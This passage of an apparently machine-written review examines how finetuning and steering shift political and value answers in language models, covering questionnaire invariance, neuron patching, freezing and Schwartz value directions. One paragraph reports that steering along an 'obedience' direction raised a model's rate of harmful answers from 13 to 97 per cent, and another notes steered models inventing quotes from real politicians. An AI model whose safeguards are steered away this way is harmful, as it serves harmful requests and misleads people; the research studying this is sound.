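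Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI systems and develop new ones. In their view, a human test is calibrated on a particular population, and using it elsewhere is like holding a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a reading even though the robot has no pulse. In one of their examples, the statement "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 in people and 0.25 in GPT-4, so the trait explained 36 per cent of the variation in people's answers but only 6 per cent in GPT-4's. The GPT-4 loading comes from repeated runs of one model, and they acknowledge that treating such runs as a population is disputable.

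Their argument also applies to comparisons between models. Finetuning a model on legal questions would raise its score on a general knowledge test with many legal questions, but they say it would be absurd to call this a rise in general intelligence. They conclude that researchers can't assume invariance between models with different finetuning. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* is less definite. It requires invariance for comparisons of average scores between people and models, but says only that comparisons between versions of a model may need it.

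Replacing human questionnaires would not remove this problem, because a test written for language models and calibrated on base models could still measure something different after finetuning. A study of spread also doesn't need to place a model on the human scale, so it can use a statement from a human survey simply as a question with a known subject, provided it tests how the statement works in the models it compares.

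### Whether strict invariance is too demanding

Many human questionnaires also fail invariance tests. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) reviews a long dispute among researchers who compare values across countries. Christian Welzel and others consider strict invariance too restrictive, while Bart Meuleman and others reply that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. Welzel's index of emancipative values, which covers subjects such as autonomy and equality, does not meet the standard across countries.

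When a questionnaire fails the scalar step after finetuning, the harm depends on whether the items shifted in the same direction. Suppose it has 20 forward-keyed items, each with a loading of 0.6. If finetuning adds a random change to each item, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, the changes mostly cancel out and the typical error in the estimated trait shift is only 0.11. Discarding the questionnaire would then be too strict. But if finetuning adds 0.3 to every item, the estimate is off by 0.5, and using 200 items instead of 20 would not reduce the error.

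Some conclusions also require less invariance than others. Didenko and colleagues judge their test of cultural values by whether 20 models rank in the same order when the role, topic, language or temperature changes. The order was fairly stable, even though scores sometimes shifted by more than 20 per cent of the scale. A stable order is enough to say which of two finetuned models leans further right, but calculating a spillover ratio requires the size of each change.

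## Evidence from inside the network: shared and topic-specific components

Questionnaires and essays show only what a model writes. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also look inside the network for what changed along with the answers. If a single latent trait causes a broad shift in attitudes, some part of the network may correspond to that trait.

### Activations, directions and patching

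A language model converts text into lists of numbers and recalculates them layer by layer until it can predict the next word. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the text, whereas the model's weights stay the same until someone trains it further. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is a single number.

A direction gives a weight to each number in such a list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the text's position along the direction, which might track how Republican the text sounds. If the activations are (2, 1, 0) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the position is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Researchers call it steering when they add some amount of the direction to the activations. Adding half the direction in this example raises the position to 2.5. They can also remove the direction, which they call ablation. Here that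 means subtracting twice the direction, which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0) and a position of zero.

Activation patching copies activations from one model into another while the second processes a text. If the second model's output then becomes more like the first's, the copied activations affect that output. Finding a direction that merely predicts political lean is weaker evidence, because a network can contain information it doesn't use.

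For a component of the network to be the internal counterpart of a latent trait, training on any one topic must change it, and altering it directly must change the answers on every topic that depends on the trait. Under the factor model, altering the component should also change the answers in the same proportions as finetuning does, whichever topic the training covered.

### Left- and right-leaning copies of one model

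Zhang and colleagues looked for such a component in two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used the slanted answers that Chen and colleagues had written on six topics. For each topic, they finetuned one copy of the model on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning ones. They then ran the same text through both copies and scored each neuron in the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately:

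score = √(average of (activation in right copy − activation in left copy)²)

For each topic, they listed the 5 per cent of neurons with the highest scores. They called the neurons on all six lists general political neurons and the rest of each list topic-specific, so even a neuron on five lists counts as topic-specific.

General neurons made up about 4.35 per cent of the total and topic-specific ones about 0.65 per cent, so 87 per cent of each list was common to all six topics. Six unrelated lists of that length would share almost no neurons. However, the overlap need not be political, because some neurons have much larger activations than others and could rank highly for any pair of finetuned models. Comparing a copy of the model trained on formal cooking advice with one trained on chatty cooking advice would show how many of the general neurons are related to politics.

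The score also squares each difference, which discards its direction. A neuron that is more active in the right-leaning copy after training on crime, but less active after training on race, can still count as general, even though a latent trait should move the same way in both cases.

The patching experiment is better evidence. Zhang and colleagues recorded the chosen neurons' activations in a right-leaning copy and inserted them into the base model while it wrote its answers. Patching the general neurons moved the answers to the right on all topics. Patching a topic's own neurons moved the answers on that topic and had little effect on the others. But the general group was almost seven times as large, so its broader effect could be partly due to its size. It is also unclear from the paper whether the copy that supplied the activations had been trained on the topic of the question. A shift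 in answers about race would be much stronger evidence of spread if the activations came from a copy trained on crime than from one trained on race.

The test prompt may exaggerate the shifts. It instructs the model to write a response "reflecting a leaning perspective", without naming a side, and to make sure an evaluator can infer its stance. GPT-4o-mini then labels each answer left or right, so the scores measure which side a model picks when told to pick one. A slight change in the model's inclinations could switch an entire answer from one side to the other, even if the model would have given an ordinary user a balanced reply both before and after training.

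### Freezing the general neurons

If the general neurons carry the spread, stopping the training from changing them should confine its effect to the target topic. Zhang and colleagues repeated the right-wing finetuning with these neurons' output weights and biases frozen. As a control, they froze randomly chosen neurons instead. They measured spread by the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which here is the typical size of the change on the other five topics:

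RMSE = √(average of (score after training − base score)²)

Scores run from −1 (left) to +1 (right), so a change of 0.85 on a topic means about 42 more answers in every 100 were right-wing. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns compare ordinary finetuning with finetuning in which the general neurons were frozen.

| Training topic | Ordinary finetuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen | Fall | Relative fall |
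|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 | 0.414 | 49% |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 | 0.239 | 46% |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 | 0.243 | 36% |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 | 0.200 | 29% |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 | 0.103 | 21% |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 | 0.042 | 8% |
| *Average* | *0.629* | *0.422* | *0.687* | *0.207* | *31%* |

Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 20.6 per cent for this model. That figure appears to be the average fall of 0.207 points written as a percentage. Relative to the spread under ordinary finetuning, the reduction is about 31 per cent, so the paper understates its result. It also understates the results for both Qwen models, whose falls of about 0.20 points are relative reductions of 35 and 36 per cent. For Llama-3.2-3B, the paper reports 20.3 per cent, but its table gives an average fall of 0.152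 points, a relative reduction of 38 per cent.

Freezing the general neurons reduced the spread in all 24 combinations of model and training topic, and Zhang and colleagues report that it left the shift on the target topic intact. The reduction is therefore unlikely to be just noise or the result of weaker training. Individual figures are less reliable. In the race row, freezing random neurons raised the RMSE by 0.200, almost as much as freezing the general ones lowered it on average. The small fall for science could easily be due to chance. The result for science was also different in Llama-3.2-3B, where freezing reduced the spread by 40 per cent.

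About two thirds of the spread remained even with the general neurons frozen. This doesn't rule out a shared component, because the freezing fixed what each general neuron passes on when it is active, but not how active it is. Training could still alter earlier layers, which would change the general neurons' activations and, through them, the answers on every topic. Holding the activations at their base values would be a fairer test.

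Lengthening the lists gave a result that is harder to explain. When Zhang and colleagues used the top 25 per cent of neurons for each topic instead of the top 5, the average RMSE for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.579, close to its value with no freezing. Yet the longer lists include every neuron in the shorter ones, so the original general neurons were still frozen. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to longer lists separating general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. Training may also have produced the same broad change by altering whatever was not frozen. If so, the general neurons are a convenient route for the spread but not its only source.

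### Directions that change political answers

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that separates Republican from Democratic text, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and no finetuning. In the earliest layers, the best direction did little better than chance. At layer 18 of 32, it ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one about 94 per cent of the time. When asked, the model named the right party for only 64 per cent of tweets, so its activations contained much more partisan information than its answers did.

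Steering along this direction changed how the model completed political sentences. When pushed left, it wrote that Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, would be fairer and more effective. When pushed right, it described the same proposal as "a nightmare for taxpayers". Steering did not always change the position, however. In the Tam examples, the completions were against repealing Obamacare in both directions, but they attributed this view to a Democratic senator in one case and to medical associations in the other. The model also made up statements by real politicians and commentators. A direction learned from tweets captures how partisans write and whom they quote, as well as the policies they support.

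Ablating the direction did not make the model neutral. Its completion about Medicare for All was still recognisably conservative, and the one about repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy more than one dimension. As further evidence, Tam notes that the difference between the average Republican and average Democratic activations separated the tweets much less well than the trained direction did. That comparison is weak evidence, because the trained direction is also a single direction and can do better by ignoring variation unrelated to party. The lean that remained after ablation is stronger evidence, though later layers might also have rebuilt the information that ablation removed.

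*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2026) more directly supports the idea of several dimensions. It reports finding separate directions for easily confused political concepts in eight open-weight models, and using those directions to produce answers with a chosen leaning.

Interventions can also change questionnaire answers. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) altered attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They tested which heads in Llama-3.1-8B best distinguished liberal from conservative texts, then steered the top 256, a quarter of the total. The model's average position on the Political Compass Test moved in the intended direction under all 11 phrasings of the English prompt. Steering with directions found in English texts also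 worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

The push was 25 times each head's normal variation along its direction, strong enough to sometimes disrupt the answers. In Turkish, steering towards liberal answers raised the average number of unusable replies per test from 0.6 to 32.8. Gurgurov and colleagues also measured only the quiz's economic and social scores, each of which combines many propositions. The shifts therefore don't show whether the intervention moved every topic or only a few sensitive items, and a test of a common trait would need to distinguish these.

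### Schwartz's circle inside the network

Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, which gives research on values a more exact prediction to test. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each of Schwartz's ten values. They collected a model's answers to thousands of real user queries, had GPT-4o-mini mark the ones that expressed the value, and took the difference between the average activations for marked and unmarked answers. They did this once with no special instructions and once with instructions to prioritise the value, then extracted the axis the two directions shared.

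In Qwen2.5-7B, two dimensions captured 72.5 per cent of the variance among these ten shared axes, compared with about 22 per cent expected if the axes were unrelated. Related values clustered broadly as Schwartz's theory predicts. The 72.5 per cent measures variance among the axes, so it doesn't mean that two traits explain that share of the variation in the model's answers about values. A network might also arrange values this way because it has learned how people talk about them, just as GPT-4o can predict how people's attitudes correlate.

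In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of finding value directions, dividing the circle more finely, into 20 values. They checked across all 190 pairs whether directions for neighbouring values were more alike than directions for opposite ones. The rank correlation with the theory reached 0.51 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, a clear but loose resemblance. The p-value (below 10⁻¹³) overstates the certainty because its calculation assumes that the 190 pairs are independent, when they come from only 20 directions.

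That result came from directions computed from differences between activations. When the researchers instead optimised directions to produce the desired answers, the correlation with the circle was at most 0.12. The optimised directions changed the target value about as well, but they affected other values less predictably, whereas steering with the activation-based directions tended to favour compatible values over opposing ones. The researchers removed each direction's average effect on all the other values, so a general preference for value-laden answers can't explain the pattern.

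A direction can therefore change the answers a researcher is targeting without resembling a human value. Finetuning also optimises a model to produce particular answers, so it may find similar shortcuts. If it does, the circle would be a poor guide to which other values will change. The match with the circle was also weaker after instruction tuning, with a best correlation of 0.33, and the models that companies finetune have usually already been instruction-tuned.

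### Personas, tone and obedience as common causes

A component can be common to many topics without being ideological. Han and colleagues found one that was largely obedience to instructions. For each of ten values, they subtracted the uninstructed direction from the instructed one. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the average difference raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers on one standard test from 13 to 97 per cent.

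This non-ideological component can also raise questionnaire scores. The researchers took the instructed direction for each value and removed the part it shared with the uninstructed direction. Steering Qwen2.5-7B along the remainder still raised its English questionnaire ratings by an average of 1.31 points on a six-point scale, compared with 2.44 for the complete instructed direction. Someone who knew only that one intervention had raised the ratings for all ten values might have concluded that the model's values had changed.

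Word associations are another possibility. When Graham and colleagues tested physical directions, training GPT-4.1 on right-leaning economics also made it choose starboard, the right side of a ship, over port more often, up from 47 to 58 per cent of the time. A component linking the different senses of "right" could change along with political answers, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this in GPT-4.1's activations.

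Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and other researchers introduced in 2025 as directions for character traits, offer a broader explanation. If slanted training moves a model along one of these directions, the model may answer many questions as a different sort of character would, and its opinions, tone and willingness to take sides could all change together. Persona and value directions seem related. Han and colleagues found that the persona vectors for altruism and forgiveness were more similar to their directions for benevolence than to their directions for power.

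A persona could also explain mixed political shifts, such as those that followed training on the professor's musical opinions. In the factor model, it is still a latent trait, with positive loadings on some topics and negative loadings on others. So the idea of one common cause could be correct even if "ideology" is the wrong name for it.

The patching results make a common cause more plausible than if each topic had its own neurons, but they don't identify that cause, since the general neurons may partly encode tone, persona and obedience. To separate these, researchers could take an open-weight model finetuned on economics and measure how far its activations have shifted along political, persona and style directions. They could then reverse one shift at a time and see how many of the changed answers on prisons, immigration and the environment return to their original values. If the cause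 is political, reversing the political shift should restore those answers in proportion to their loadings and leave the new prose style unchanged. If reversing the style shift restores them just as well, it would be hard to call the cause political.
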